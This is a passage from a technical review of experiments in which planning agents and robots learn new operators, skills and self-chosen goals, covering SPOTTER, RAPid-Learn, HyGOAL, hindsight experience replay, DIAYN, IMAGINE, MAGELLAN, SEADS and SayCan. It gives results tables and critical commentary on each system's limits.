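| go to door, use key | holding the key; nothing directly ahead; door locked, in the same room and not blocked |
| pick up key, go to door, use key | facing the key; hands free; door locked, in the same room and not blocked |
| go to key, pick up key, go to door, use key | facing the ball; hands free; key in the same room; door locked, in the same room and not blocked |

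Each row is a candidate for the new operator's effects, because the old operators can reach the goal from there. The last row describes the result of moving the ball. It includes "facing the ball" only because the agent happened to be facing it when the planner found the plan.

SPOTTER gives each subgoal its own learner, which uses *Q-learning*. The learner keeps an estimate $q(s,a)$ of the discounted reward to expect after primitive action $a$ in state $s$, and corrects it after every step:

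$$q(s,a) \leftarrow q(s,a) + \alpha\left[r + \gamma \max_{a'} q(s',a') - q(s,a)\right].$$

The reward $r$ is 1 if the subgoal holds in the new state $s'$ and 0 otherwise. The learning rate $\alpha$ is 0.1 and the discount factor $\gamma$ is 0.99. The formula uses the best next action, whatever the agent does next, so all the learners can learn from the same agent's wandering.

A learned policy becomes an operator once SPOTTER has found preconditions for it. To test a set of predicates $P$, SPOTTER takes the states $S_P$ in which $P$ holds and averages the values $v(s)$ that the learner assigns to them. It accepts $P$ if

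$$\frac{1}{|S_P|}\sum_{s \in S_P} v(s) > 0.9.$$

SPOTTER begins with full descriptions of the states the planner can reach from the start. It then shortens each description by keeping only what it shares with other states the learner has visited, as long as the average stays above 0.9. Each resulting set of preconditions is therefore part of a state the planner can reach, which is one of the conditions for a new operator to be useful.

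If a learner's reward ends at the subgoal, a state has a value above 0.9 when the policy gets there within 11 steps, since $0.99^{10} \approx 0.904$. But the average over several states can exceed 0.9 even if the policy never succeeds from one of them. If 19 states have a value of 0.95 and the twentieth has a value of 0, the average is 0.9025. SPOTTER would therefore accept preconditions that cover the twentieth state, and a plan could fail there. The plan graph of Konidaris and colleagues is stricter because it requires that an option can start in every state where the previous one may end.

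The new operator has the subgoal as its effects and makes every other predicate unknown, because SPOTTER doesn't learn which predicates the policy leaves unchanged. The planner may therefore miss plans that need another predicate to stay true. SPOTTER repeats the whole process until the agent completes a run by planning alone.

### Three puzzles

Sarathy and colleagues ran SPOTTER 10 times on three puzzles in a fixed order. Puzzle 1 has no ball, and the planner can almost always solve it. Puzzle 2 adds the ball. Puzzle 3 has the same layout as puzzle 2, but the agent must reach a green square in the far corner of the right-hand room. The agent had 10,000 attempts at the first puzzle, 20,000 at the second and 10,000 at the third, and earned more reward for faster solutions.

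SPOTTER learned to move the ball in puzzle 2. In puzzle 3 it used the new operator in its plans without further learning, and its reward didn't drop when the goal changed.

For comparison, the researchers trained three Q-learning agents that had no planner. One used only primitive actions. The other two could also run SPOTTER's handwritten programs, and one of these used the programs' results to improve its estimates for primitive actions too. Each agent took 800,000 to 1,000,000 attempts to settle on a good policy, at least 20 times as many as SPOTTER used for all three puzzles. Much of this gap reflects SPOTTER's nearly complete planning model, which the other agents lacked.

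With enough training, the Q-learning agents overtook SPOTTER on each puzzle. Sarathy and colleagues say this is because the handwritten programs aren't the most efficient possible and some tasks take longer when split into subgoals. One learned operator they print suggests another reason, since it applies only when the agent is holding the key and ends with the agent's hands free. An agent that used it would pick up the key, put it down to move the ball, and pick it up again. The operator also has more than 140 preconditions, most of them about numbered objects other than the key, the ball and the door.

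### Thousands of versions of one operator

SPOTTER normally adds an operator as soon as its preconditions pass the threshold. In a second experiment, Sarathy and colleagues let it keep learning in puzzle 2 for 50,000 attempts and recorded the operators it generated. A single learner generated 9,049 operators by attempt 29,500 and none after that. They all had the same policy and effects, and differed only in their preconditions.

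The lists of preconditions got shorter as the learner found good actions for more states. They stopped shrinking shortly after 10,000 attempts, because still shorter lists would have covered states that the agent had rarely visited. For a while the new operators had longer lists, and then a second group included the most general operators. By attempt 30,000, nearly every operator had a more general alternative, whose preconditions were a strict subset of its own.

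An agent that adds an operator at the first opportunity can plan sooner, but the operator applies in fewer situations. If it adds every version it finds, thousands of near-copies will slow down later searches. Waiting avoids both problems but takes more exploration.

### What SPOTTER depends on

SPOTTER's learned policy is a table of what to do in each exact state of the grid, so the operator would no longer work if the door moved by a single cell. Sarathy and colleagues suggest that an agent could instead learn programs, which might apply to any layout. SPOTTER also finds preconditions by going through all the states one by one, which is impossible for a robot with continuous sensor readings. The grid is deterministic, and in a noisier world SPOTTER would need a better way to judge whether an operator is reliable. The researchers also chose the order of the puzzles so that the second would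 teach something useful for the third.

SPOTTER doesn't add new predicates either. The designers supplied the predicate `blocked`, although none of their operators could make it false. Without that predicate, the planner might not be able to distinguish a doorway with a ball in it from a clear one, and SPOTTER would have no subgoal to learn.

Finally, the agent has to reach, by chance, a state from which the planner has a plan. Suppose the key were also behind an obstacle that no operator moves. The planner would find no plan until the agent had removed both obstacles in the same attempt, and removing just one would earn no reward. If random exploration clears each obstacle in one attempt out of 100, and the two are independent, it clears both in one out of 10,000.

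### Plans that fail when the agent carries them out

A planner can also find a plan that fails because the world has changed since the planner's operators were written. *RAPid-Learn* (Goel, Shukla and colleagues, 2022) studies this problem in a 12-by-12 grid modelled on Minecraft, where the agent has to make a pogo stick from wood and rubber. In the hardest test, rubber comes only from a new kind of tree, and the agent has to place a tap next to it. The planner still predicts that the old way of extracting rubber will work, so the plan fails at that step.

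RAPid-Learn then uses reinforcement learning to get past the failure. The agent gains 1,000 points for reaching a state that the failed operator or later steps of the plan should have produced, if the planner has a plan from there to the goal. It loses 350 points if it reaches such a state after wasting materials it needs later, and one point for every other step. The old plan supplies these target states in advance, whereas SPOTTER has no subgoals until its exploration succeeds.

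This also helps with a second obstacle. After learning to get rubber, the agent is facing a tree it can't break, so the next operator fails too. RAPid-Learn treats this failure as a separate problem and learns another policy.

The researchers compared three versions of RAPid-Learn with two reinforcement-learning agents that had mastered the original task and had to adapt without a planner. Two versions use information from the planner to guide exploration, by sometimes starting next to a new object and by favouring new actions and the action that failed. The ranges below span each group's averages.

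| Change to the world | Steps to adapt, RAPid-Learn | Success afterwards | Steps to adapt, no planner | Success afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| rubber only from a new tree, with a tap | 28,500–37,300 | 91–95% | did not converge | – |
| trees need an axe and the crafting table is on fire | 4,020–6,930 | 97–98% | 176,000–808,000 | 92–93% |
| trees need an axe, which the agent must fetch | 1,300–2,350 | 84–95% | 98,000–557,000 | 90–92% |
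| crafting table on fire, water to fetch | 4,400–8,610 | 98–99% | 167,000–790,000 | 90–94% |
| trees yield only planks, by scraping | 1,720–6,820 | 86–96% | 68,600–193,000 | 93–94% |

RAPid-Learn adapted at least ten times faster wherever a comparison was possible, but it wasn't always more reliable. In the axe-fetching and scraping tasks, two of its three versions were less successful than the agents without a planner. Guided exploration helped with the rubber tree, but the unguided version was the fastest and most successful at scraping.

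Most of these changes also gave the agent new primitive actions, such as placing the tap or spraying water. The agent therefore gained new abilities and learned to use them, whereas SPOTTER's agent could already move the ball from the start.

RAPid-Learn stores the policy it learns as a fallback for the operator that failed, rather than adding a new operator. The planner keeps using the old operator's description, so it doesn't account for changes such as material the policy uses up. Goel and colleagues write that turning such a policy into an operator is difficult when a neural network represents it, and leave this for future work. For example, one policy is hard to turn into an operator because the agent has to stand one cell away from the tree to place the tap, and the planner has no predicate for that position.

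They call their problem a "stretch" task, following Sarathy and colleagues. But a stretch task by definition has no plan, and RAPid-Learn assumes that a plan always exists. With the ball in front of the door, RAPid-Learn would have no plan to start from.

### The same idea on a simulated robot arm

*A Framework for Neurosymbolic Goal-Conditioned Continual Learning in Open World Environments*, by Lorang, Goel and colleagues, tests a related system, HyGOAL, on a simulated arm that moves a can from one bin to another. HyGOAL starts with working programs for the operators "pick", "reach" and "place". The researchers then introduce five changes, one after another, each of which makes "reach" fail.

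HyGOAL aims for the failed operator's intended effects, but it also looks for other states from which it can resume a plan. Whenever the arm enters a symbolic state that the system hasn't checked, the planner looks for a plan from there, and the system tries it in the changed world. If the plan works, the state becomes another target. The learner takes the target as an input, so it can use one policy for several targets. It also replays past attempts as if other states had been the target, which lets it learn from failures.

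If the arm learns to reach a target that lacks the failed operator's effects, HyGOAL adds an operator. Its precondition is the entire symbolic state in which the failure occurred, and its effects are whatever the policy changed. The planner can use this operator in later plans, which is an advance on RAPid-Learn. But the operator applies only when the current state matches that one, whereas SPOTTER searches for more general preconditions.

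Lorang and colleagues compared HyGOAL with an extended version of RAPid-Learn and with a system that uses temporal logic to guide learning. Each run ended when the arm succeeded more than 80% of the time, or after 500,000 steps if it never did. The figures are averages over ten runs.

| Change | HyGOAL: steps, success | RAPid-Learn: steps, success | Temporal logic: steps, success |
|---|---|---|---|
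| plate with a hole over the bin | 398,000, 41% | 478,000, 18% | 416,000, 21% |
| bin raised by 15 cm | 166,000, 91% | 214,000, 84% | 162,000, 76% |
| pole between the bins | 390,000, 38% | 362,000, 66% | 500,000, 4% |
| locked door between the bins | 138,000, 90% | 294,000, 72% | 396,000, 21% |
| light off, so sensors give false readings | 264,000, 80% | 310,000, 73% | 416,000, 23% |

A fourth agent, which used reinforcement learning without a planner, never succeeded at any of them. Lorang and colleagues write that HyGOAL was best on both measures in four of the five tests, but in their figures the temporal-logic system adapted slightly faster to the raised bin. The results also vary widely between runs. HyGOAL's 41% with the plate, for example, has a standard deviation of 50 percentage points, so most runs either succeeded or failed almost completely. Ten runs are too few to rank the systems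 firmly where their results are close.

The researchers also tried starting each new policy from the previous one, hoping that a robot that had learned to pick up an apple would learn faster with an orange. This raised HyGOAL's success with the plate from 41% to 61% but lowered it in the other four tests, including from 90% to 51% with the locked door and from 80% to 30% with the light off. They suggest that transfer does harm when the agent first has to unlearn something. HyGOAL also relies on a fixed function to translate sensor readings into predicates, but *Recover, Discover, Plan*, the 2026 system in which a robot learns to open a drawer, invents a predicate for what the new skill achieves.

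### Adding learned policies to a plan library

Some planners break a task into smaller ones using a library of stored *methods*, rather than searching through single operators. Each method consists of actions or other methods and has its own preconditions and effects. In *Towards life-long adaptive agents*, Parashar, Goel and colleagues let an agent add learned policies to such a library.

In their Minecraft test, the agent has a stored plan for fetching a gold block from the next room. The researchers replace the open doorway with a glass wall, and the agent has no model of glass. It detects a change by comparing its laser scans, cell by cell, with those from its last successful run. It then uses Q-learning, with the preconditions of the plan's remaining methods as targets. Every action carries a one-point penalty, which is reduced by a random amount of up to half a point if the action makes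 the room more like it was before, as breaking the glass does.

The result is a new method whose precondition is the state where the plan failed and whose effect is the target the agent reached. The library grows much as SPOTTER's set of operators does, but the agent does not try to find more general preconditions.

An agent that learned with only the gold block as its goal never reached it in 1,000 attempts. An agent given the plan's targets could learn, and the discounts made it learn faster. In a second test, a simulated arm had to clear cubes away before it could pick up a can. The arm that received discounts began to succeed consistently about 750 attempts earlier than one that didn't. It also found the solution with the fewest moves, which the other arm had not found after 3,000 attempts.

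Parashar and colleagues assume that sensors are perfect and that the world changes only when someone adds objects. A single cell that differs from the stored scan counts as a change, so ordinary sensor noise would trigger learning repeatedly.

### Recombining skills that a robot already has

The 2022 survey *Creative Problem Solving in Artificially Intelligent Agents* sorts such systems into three categories from Boden's work on creativity. *Exploratory* methods search a wide space of possibilities, guided by a reward or a rule of thumb. *Combinational* methods put together things the agent already knows. *Transformational* methods restate what the agent knows in a form that makes a solution easier to find.

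The survey classes SPOTTER as transformational, grouping it with systems that change actions "at a strictly symbolic level" and leave the underlying movements unchanged. This doesn't seem right, since SPOTTER uses a reward to learn a new policy as well as a new operator. By the survey's own definitions, SPOTTER, RAPid-Learn and HyGOAL all look exploratory.

Other systems in the survey get new actions by altering old ones. Gizzi, Castro and Sinapov (2019) had a robot split its recorded movement for pushing a button into two parts, "press" and "release", which it could then use on other objects. In later work by Gizzi and other colleagues, a robot discovered a gentler "nudge" by varying the speed of a push that knocked an object off a surface.

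In *Automatic Extension of a Symbolic Mobile Manipulation Skill Set*, Förster, Ott and colleagues built a system that fits the combinational category. Their simulated robot has an arm on a mobile base and four skills: navigate, grasp, place, and move (which can pull open a drawer). A user asks it to put a cup inside a drawer. The designers have supplied the predicate `inside` and a way to check it, but no operator has `inside` among its effects. The planner can therefore express the goal but can't find a plan to reach it, as with the open door in SPOTTER's puzzle.

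The robot tries sequences of skills in a physics simulator until one achieves the goal. The full solution has eight steps, from going to the drawer to placing the cup, but the robot only has to guess the *key actions*, "move drawer" and "place cup", because the planner can work out the steps that satisfy their preconditions. With four skills, there are $4^8 = 65{,}536$ sequences of eight steps but only 16 of two. Choosing objects and positions makes both numbers much larger, but the robot still avoids most of the search by using the old operators.

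Once a sequence works, the system removes any unnecessary steps and adds the rest to the planner's model as a *meta-action*, with `inside` as an effect. It also replays the sequence to find side effects that later steps may depend on, such as the drawer being open, so that in future the robot opens the drawer only if it is closed. At first the meta-action applies only to the objects the robot has tested. If the user later asks for a bottle in another drawer, the system lifts this restriction and checks whether the old solution still works.

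Förster and colleagues tested their system on eight tasks, with 20 runs per task and a limit of 15 minutes per run. They compared several versions of it with Monte Carlo tree search, which builds a tree of possible action sequences by simulating them. On average, their system had a 29% higher success rate and was 68% faster. In the hardest task, the robot had to move a cube from one covered container to another, which takes at least 12 steps. Most versions rarely managed this unless a user suggested the key actions. After solving it once, the robot could do the same with a toy duck and no longer failed.

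The duck and SPOTTER's third puzzle provide evidence about whether the planner can use what the agent learned to reach a different goal, which is the main reason for adding an operator. The experiments on RAPid-Learn, HyGOAL and the plan library don't test this. They mainly measure how quickly an agent gets past an obstacle and how reliably it does so afterwards.

In Förster and colleagues' simulation, the robot teleports to its destination and grasps each object in a way defined in advance. Their results therefore concern the search for action sequences and don't show how well a real robot would carry them out.

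A meta-action also contains no new movement, so it couldn't open a drawer that needs an unusual jiggle. But the robot's skills take objects and positions as inputs, so its meta-action should still work if someone moves the drawer. SPOTTER, by contrast, would have to learn its operator again if the door moved by one cell.

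## Simulation experiments in which agents set goals before they can reach them

SPOTTER, RAPid-Learn and HyGOAL started learning only when they had no plan or their plan had failed. An agent can instead pick a goal it can't yet reach and practise until it can, whether or not anyone has asked for that goal.

An agent that practises many goals usually learns a *goal-conditioned policy* $\pi(s, g)$, whose inputs are the state $s$ and the goal $g$. *Hindsight Experience Replay* (Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) represents each goal by a test $f_g(s)$, which equals 1 in states that satisfy the goal and 0 in all others. The agent loses a point at every step where the test gives 0. For the corridor robot, $g$ could be any position between 0 and 10 metres. The robot could then express "halfway" as $g = 5$ and practise stopping at that point, although neither of its two skills ends there.

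An agent needs some way to choose its next goal. *Intrinsic motivation* is the general name for signals that an agent generates itself, independent of any assigned task. *Synthesizing Evolving Symbolic Representations for Autonomous Systems* (Sartor, Oddi and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes knowledge-based signals, which depend on how well the agent predicts the world, from competence-based signals, which depend on how much its skills improve.

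### Relabelling failures as successes

An agent rewarded only for reaching its goal has nothing to learn from until it gets there. Andrychowicz and colleagues illustrate this with a row of $n$ bits, each 0 or 1. The agent flips one bit per step and has $n$ steps to match a randomly chosen target row. With 40 bits there are about 1.1 trillion possible rows, so an untrained agent's chance of hitting the target in one 40-step attempt is at most about 1 in 27 billion.

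Their remedy, hindsight experience replay, treats a failed attempt at one goal as a successful attempt at another:

1. Pick a goal $g$ and a starting state, and run the current policy.
2. Store every step of the attempt, together with $g$ and the reward.
3. Pick one or more states that the agent reached in the attempt. For each such state $g'$, store the steps again with $g'$ as the goal and the rewards recalculated.
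4. Train the policy on a random sample of stored steps, and repeat.

Suppose the row has three bits, the agent starts at 000 and the goal is 111. The agent flips the first bit, the second, and then the first again, which gives 100, 110 and 010. It loses a point for each step. When the agent stores the same steps with 010 as the goal, the last one counts as a success. The steps are still valid with the new goal because the goal affects which actions the agent chooses but not what those actions do.

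A standard deep-learning version of Q-learning solved the task with up to 13 bits, or up to 50 with relabelling. The researchers also trained a simulated robot arm to push a box, slide a puck to a target beyond its reach, and lift a box to a point in the air. The arm learned none of these tasks without relabelling, but it learned all three almost perfectly with the best relabelling scheme, which used four or eight states from later in the same attempt.

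In the lifting task, half of the training attempts began with the box already in the gripper, because no policy had learned the task otherwise. Andrychowicz and colleagues later found that the arm could learn without this help if some of the goals were on the table and others in the air. Practising the easier goals on the table evidently prepared it for those in the air.

Relabelling would also help SPOTTER's agent when two obstacles block the way, because removing just one of them would count as reaching a smaller goal.

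Relabelling only adds goals that the agent has already reached. The original targets can lie outside its past experience, but they come from the researchers' program. The policy can still generalise to new goals. With 50 bits there are about a million billion possible rows, so almost every test target is one the agent has never produced before.

### Practising skills that look different

Eysenbach, Gupta and colleagues (2018), in *Diversity is All You Need*, did without explicit goals. Their method, DIAYN, gives the agent a fixed number of skills, which at first differ only in their number $z$. The agent draws a skill at random for each attempt and follows it throughout. A second neural network, the discriminator, estimates from the current state which skill is running. The agent's reward is

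$$r_z(s) = \log q(z \mid s) - \log p(z),$$

where $q(z \mid s)$ is the probability that the discriminator gives to the right skill and $p(z)$ is the probability of drawing that skill. With six skills, $p(z) = 1/6$. The reward is zero when the discriminator can only guess, and $\log 6 \approx 1.79$ when it is certain. A skill therefore earns more by going where the other skills don't go.

The full objective is $H[Z] - H[Z \mid S] + H[A \mid S, Z]$, where $H$ measures uncertainty about skills $Z$ or actions $A$, and $S$ is the state. To maximize it, the agent should choose all skills equally often, make the current skill identifiable from each state, and otherwise act as randomly as possible within each skill. The randomness pushes skills apart, because random actions near the border between two skills' regions lead to states where the skills are harder to tell apart. For two skills on an open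 square grid, the researchers proved that splitting the grid into equal halves is close to the optimum. The objective favours short borders, so on a map with rooms it tends to divide the map at doorways, much like the places people chose for the hallway options.

DIAYN fixes the probability of drawing each skill. An earlier method learned these probabilities, drew the most distinctive skills more often, and soon practised only a handful.

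With DIAYN, a simulated two-legged runner learned to run forwards and backwards at various speeds, do flips and fall over. A four-legged "ant" learned to jump and to walk along many curves, though never in a straight line. To test whether such skills were useful, Eysenbach and colleagues had the ant visit five points in a set order and rewarded it only for reaching each one. A controller that chose a new skill every 100 steps outperformed three standard methods that worked with motor commands directly. It did better still when the researchers gave DIAYN a hint about what the task would require, by having it distinguish skills by the ant's centre of mass.

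DIAYN's repertoire of skills has gaps, and the agent can't set goals to fill them. The researchers showed the system recordings of four movements by the two-legged runner and had the discriminator pick the skill that best matched each one. It found matches for standing upright, flipping and falling on its face, but no skill came close to a handstand. The agent could not have set itself the handstand as a goal, because a skill's number has no meaning until the agent has visited some states with it. The agent can reach new states by exploring, but it can't specify them as goals beforehand.

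### Composing goals in language

An agent that uses language can describe an outcome before it has happened. In *Language as a Cognitive Tool to Imagine Goals in Curiosity-Driven Exploration*, Colas, Karch and colleagues (2020) built an agent called IMAGINE that forms new goals by recombining words. It moves around a flat simulated world where each scene has three objects. It can grasp these objects and make some of them grow. Animals grow if the agent brings them food or water, and plants grow only with water.

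After each attempt, a program simulating a parent describes what happened, for example "grasp red lion". The agent receives no instructions or scores. It adds each description to its list of goals and trains a network to predict whether a description fits a scene. It then uses the network's output as its reward.

IMAGINE composes new goals by finding two known sentences that differ in a single word and treating those two words as interchangeable. For example, "grasp red lion" and "grow red lion" make "grasp" and "grow" interchangeable. Because "grasp green tree" is also a known sentence, the agent can set itself the goal "grow green tree". The parent program never mentions growing plants, so this goal lies outside what the agent has learned about.

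Before the agent practised such goals, it treated plants like animals and brought them food as often as water. Once it began practising them, its own reward network gave a positive signal only when the agent brought water, and the agent gradually shifted to water.

Colas and colleagues measured success on goals that the parent program never described. Averaged over ten runs per condition, agents succeeded 76% of the time with imagined goals and 51% without them. This gain depended on the agent being able to transfer part of what it already knew to a new goal. The main design allows this by processing each object separately with the same network, so what the agent learns about one object carries over to others. With a policy network that took in the whole scene at once, agents succeeded 15% of the time with imagined goals and 17% without.

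IMAGINE can't compose a goal from words it has never heard. It also composes many impossible goals, such as "grow red lamp", and the agent tried to grow furniture. By the end of training, about 45% of its imagined goals were achievable. It takes half of its goals from the imagined list, so if it chooses evenly from that list, more than a quarter of its attempts are at impossible goals. A variant that composed a larger share of unachievable goals succeeded no more often, within the margin of error, than an agent that composed none.

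A large language model can propose goals without receiving any descriptions first. *LLM Agents Beyond Utility* (2025) adds this ability to ReAct, a scheme in which a language model alternates between reasoning and acting. The agent writes its own tasks in ordinary language, continues after finishing them, and leaves lasting changes in its environment. It can state the goal "the book lies open at page 40", which the robot with six predicates couldn't express. But stating the goal doesn't supply an operator for turning pages or a reliable test for whether the book is open at the right page. A new goal, like a new option, doesn't extend what the primitive actions can reach. The paper describes these agents as bounded in their implementation, though their behaviour appears unbounded.

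### Time lost on impossible goals

The more freely an agent composes goals, the more of them will be impossible, and it usually can't tell which. One response is to practise the goals on which it is improving. If $P_t(g)$ is the agent's probability of achieving goal $g$ after $t$ attempts, its *learning progress* over the next $k$ attempts is

$$LP(g) = P_{t+k}(g) - P_t(g).$$

The agent can't know its future success rate, so it uses its recent improvement as a guide. Many systems use the absolute change in success rate, $|P_t(g) - P_{t-k}(g)|$, so that the agent also returns to goals it is starting to forget.

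Suppose an agent has three goals. On 80% of its attempts, it chooses a goal with probability proportional to its learning progress on that goal. On the other 20%, it chooses at random, in case it has overlooked a goal it could make progress on.

| Goal | Earlier success rate | Current success rate | Learning progress | Share of attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| mastered | 98% | 98% | 0 | 6.7% |
| learnable | 20% | 35% | 0.15 | 86.7% |
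| impossible | 0% | 0% | 0 | 6.7% |

The agent would spend a third of its attempts on the impossible goal if it chose all its goals at random, and 60% if it practised each goal in proportion to how often it failed at it.

The agent couldn't distinguish the learnable goal from the impossible one if its success rate on the learnable goal were still zero, because its learning progress would be zero too. The agent would have to reach the learnable goal by luck at least once before the method could help.

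In *MAGELLAN*, Gaven, Carta and colleagues (2025) tried to reduce this problem by letting the agent learn from similar goals. Their agent is a small language model that acts in a text-based world called Little-Zoo. A goal consists of an instruction and a scene, such as "grow lion" with water, a carrot seed, a baby cow and a baby lion. To achieve this goal, the agent has to water the seed, feed the plant to the cow and then feed the cow to the lion. Without water, the goal is impossible, but only an agent that has worked out the whole chain of steps could tell.

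MAGELLAN trains a second copy of the language model to predict, from the text of a goal, whether the agent will succeed. It estimates learning progress by comparing the current predictor's output with an older version's. Because the predictions are based on text, practice at one goal also changes the estimates for similar goals, including some the agent has never tried. Testing the agent on every goal at regular intervals would be more accurate, but it required too much computation even for the smallest set of goals in the study.

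Gaven and colleagues trained agents on 25,000 goals for 500,000 attempts, with eight runs per method. Of these goals, 80% were impossible, 16% required only grasping something, and 0.1% (about 25) involved growing a carnivore. Agents using MAGELLAN succeeded more than 90% of the time in every category of possible goals. Agents that chose goals at random or tracked progress separately for each goal did not reach that level in every category.

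MAGELLAN learned more slowly than a method whose goals the researchers had sorted into five groups, one of which held all the impossible goals. That method tracked progress for each group. When it explored at random, it picked a group first, so one in five of its random choices was an impossible goal. MAGELLAN picks individual goals when it explores, so four in five of its random choices were impossible. Random choices make up 20% of MAGELLAN's attempts once training has settled, so at least 16% of its attempts are still at impossible goals.

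Impossible goals can waste an agent's time and also lower its success rate. At ten points in training, Gaven and colleagues replaced all the goals with new ones and continued for another 50,000 attempts. When the agent then chose goals at random, its success rate stayed, on average, below its level at the switch. They attribute this to the large share of impossible goals, which destabilised what the agent had already learned.

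Learning progress has limits even in this small world. Of the complete set of about 19.5 million goals, 92% are impossible. Random exploration was too slow to find the learnable ones within the available computing time, so the researchers reduced the share of impossible goals to 80%. The predictor can also class a goal as impossible too early. It did so with growing carnivores in one variant, in which the agent and the predictor shared more of their network, and the agent never learned to grow them.

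MAGELLAN ranks the goals on its list but doesn't compose new ones, so it can direct the agent to a goal outside its past experience only if someone has put that goal on the list. IMAGINE composes goals but has no way to rank them. The two methods look complementary, but neither experiment combines them.

People seem to use a similar signal. Gaven and colleagues cite several studies from 2021 to 2024 in which people, including four-year-olds, chose freely between activities, tracked their own progress and used it to decide what to do next. Colas and colleagues cite Vygotsky's observation that young children talk to themselves to form new plans and goals, and do so more when a task is harder. These findings make it plausible that adopting a goal before having the means to reach it is an ordinary part of human learning, but they don't show that a program will benefit from the same rule. Participants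 in the choice studies picked from activities the experimenters had prepared, probably few of them impossible, and a child who invents a goal already has years of experience of what tends to work. MAGELLAN's results come entirely from software agents.

### Turning self-chosen skills into planning symbols

A planner cannot use a policy without symbols and operators, even if the policy can reach many goals. To supply them, Oddi, Rasconi and colleagues (2019), in *Learning High-Level Planning Symbols from Intrinsically Motivated Experience*, combined GRAIL with Konidaris and colleagues' procedure for deriving symbols from skills. GRAIL stores interesting events as goals and trains a separate skill for each, concentrating on the skills that are improving. Nobody has to specify which goals the combined system practises or which symbols it uses.

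The researchers tested the procedure in a world with a row of light bulbs that a robot can switch on by touching them. In one version, bulb 1 lights up only if bulb 2 is off. The environment switches all the bulbs off from time to time, but the robot cannot. All of its skills end with some bulb on, so the procedure never creates a symbol for a bulb being off. The operator for lighting bulb 1 therefore lacks the precondition that bulb 2 is off. If a user wants both bulbs on, the planner may plan to light bulb 2 first, and the robot will then fail to light bulb 1.

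The robot often sees bulb 2 off, but the planning notation in this study doesn't let a precondition require that a symbol is false. Adding "not" to the notation would solve this, because "off" could then be written as "not on".

In another version, the robot can switch off the other five bulbs by touching bulb 6. A standard decision-tree method still gave only six symbols, one for each bulb being on, because it described the effect of touching bulb 6 using bulb 6 alone, which was enough to recognise it. When Oddi and colleagues instead used a description that covered every bulb the skill changes, they got 11 symbols, including one for each of the first five bulbs being off. The goals a user can state therefore depend on the learning method as well as on the robot's skills.

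Sartor and colleagues turned this one-way process into a loop. Their agent moves through a maze with ladders, doors and levers, and starts with five primitive actions: up, down, left, right and interact. It discovers options by repeating one action until another becomes available, as in "go left until you can go down". It then tries its options, derives symbols and operators from the results, picks a target state, and plans a route there. At the target it looks for new options, and the cycle starts again.

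The researchers compared three ways of exploring. The agent either chose options at random without any target, or planned its way to a random state that it had visited before, or planned its way to one of the visited states farthest from the start. For the last method, it picks the state $s$ with the highest value of

$$\eta(s) = \lVert s_{\text{init}} - s + Z \rVert,$$

where $s_{\text{init}}$ is the starting state and $Z$ is random noise that varies the choice. The agent had 15 cycles in each of five mazes, with ten runs per method. A run counted as a success if the planner, using only the learned symbols and operators, found a correct plan for fetching a treasure and bringing it back.

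| Maze | Random options | Random visited state | Far-off visited state |
|---|---|---|---|
| two of the smaller mazes, final cycles | 60–70% | 90–100% | about 80% |
| largest maze (at least 31 steps to solve) | at most 10% | at most 20% | 90% |

In the largest maze, an agent that starts from the entrance each time and acts at random rarely gets deep enough to discover anything new. Planning a route to the edge of the known area solves that problem, but it seems to waste time in a maze the agent can cover without it.

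The learned symbols were often imprecise. In one example, the symbol for standing on the top ladder also covered positions almost a floor below. The planner sometimes treated the agent as already at the bottom of the ladder and left out the first step, so the plan failed.

Every target in this system is a state the agent has already visited. Sartor and colleagues would like the agent to combine symbols to describe a situation it has never experienced, then aim for that situation. They leave this to future work, partly because most random combinations of symbols describe impossible situations. IMAGINE has the same difficulty with its lamps.

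In *Learning Temporally Extended Skills in Continuous Domains as Symbolic Actions for Planning*, Achterhold, Krimmel and Stueckler (2022) give the agent the symbols and leave it to learn only the skills. Their system, SEADS, learns to play board games with a manipulator such as a simulated robot arm. One of the games, Lights Out, has a board of 25 fields that are either on or off. Touching a field switches it and its direct neighbours, and the player has to turn every field off. SEADS receives the state of each field, but it has to learn how to move the arm and what a touch does.

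Its objective resembles DIAYN's, but it compares the board before a skill, $z_0$, with the board afterwards, $z_T$. For skill number $k$, it maximises

$$I(z_T; k \mid z_0) = H(z_T \mid z_0) - H(z_T \mid z_0, k).$$

The first term grows when the skills together lead to many different boards, and the second shrinks when each skill has a predictable result. SEADS also learns a model that predicts the board after each skill, which gives a planner the option model it needs. Neither hindsight experience replay nor DIAYN provides such a model.

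With the most complex manipulator, an arm with nine joints, SEADS learned an average of 23.6 of the 25 possible moves in Lights Out. It solved 94.9% of test boards up to five moves from the solution, none of which had appeared in training. Two reinforcement-learning agents without a planner made no progress with that arm.

SEADS tries to learn a skill for every change on the board. This suits a board game but would produce many useless skills in a kitchen. Its simple planner also takes more than five minutes on boards that are nine or more moves from the solution. The moves that SEADS failed to learn were mainly ones the arm never happened to trigger during training. Each is an operator the planner lacks, and some boards may have no plan without it.

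## Experiments with physical robots that acquire skills

SEADS learned with manipulators in simulation, where a program can reset the board after every attempt. A physical robot practises in real time, and someone often has to put the objects back. Engineers can avoid this by training all the skills in advance, so the robot only has to choose between them.

### SayCan and its fixed list

Ahn, Brohan and colleagues (2022), in *Do As I Can, Not As I Say*, built a well-known system of this kind, called SayCan, for a one-armed mobile robot in an office kitchen. A user makes a request in ordinary language, and a large language model helps to choose from a list of skills, each with a short description such as "find a sponge". If $i$ is the request, $s$ the current state and $\ell_\pi$ the description of skill $\pi$, the robot runs the skill with the highest value of

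$$p(\ell_\pi \mid i)\; p(c_\pi \mid s, \ell_\pi).$$

The first factor is the probability that the language model assigns to a skill's description as the next step. The second is the estimated probability that the skill would succeed from the current state, learned through reinforcement learning. The second factor is low for "pick up the apple" when no apple is in view. After each skill, the system scores the whole list again, and it stops when "done" scores highest.

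Given 101 requests in a mock kitchen, SayCan chose a suitable sequence of skills for 84% and carried out 74%. In the real kitchen, the figures were 81% and 60%. When the researchers removed SayCan's estimate of whether each skill would succeed, it chose a suitable sequence for only 67% of the requests in the mock kitchen.

Unlike a classical planner, SayCan can't report that no plan exists, because its rule always selects the highest-scoring entry on its list. If a request needs a skill that isn't on the list, the robot does something else that scores well, or stops. For example, when a user mentions a spill, the robot finds a sponge, picks it up and brings it to the user. Its skills include picking up, placing and rearranging objects, using drawers and moving around, but apparently not wiping.

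Ahn and colleagues manually expanded the list of skills to include going to a drawer, opening it and closing it. The language model then planned all 21 drawer requests correctly, but the robot completed only a third of them because its movements failed on the rest.

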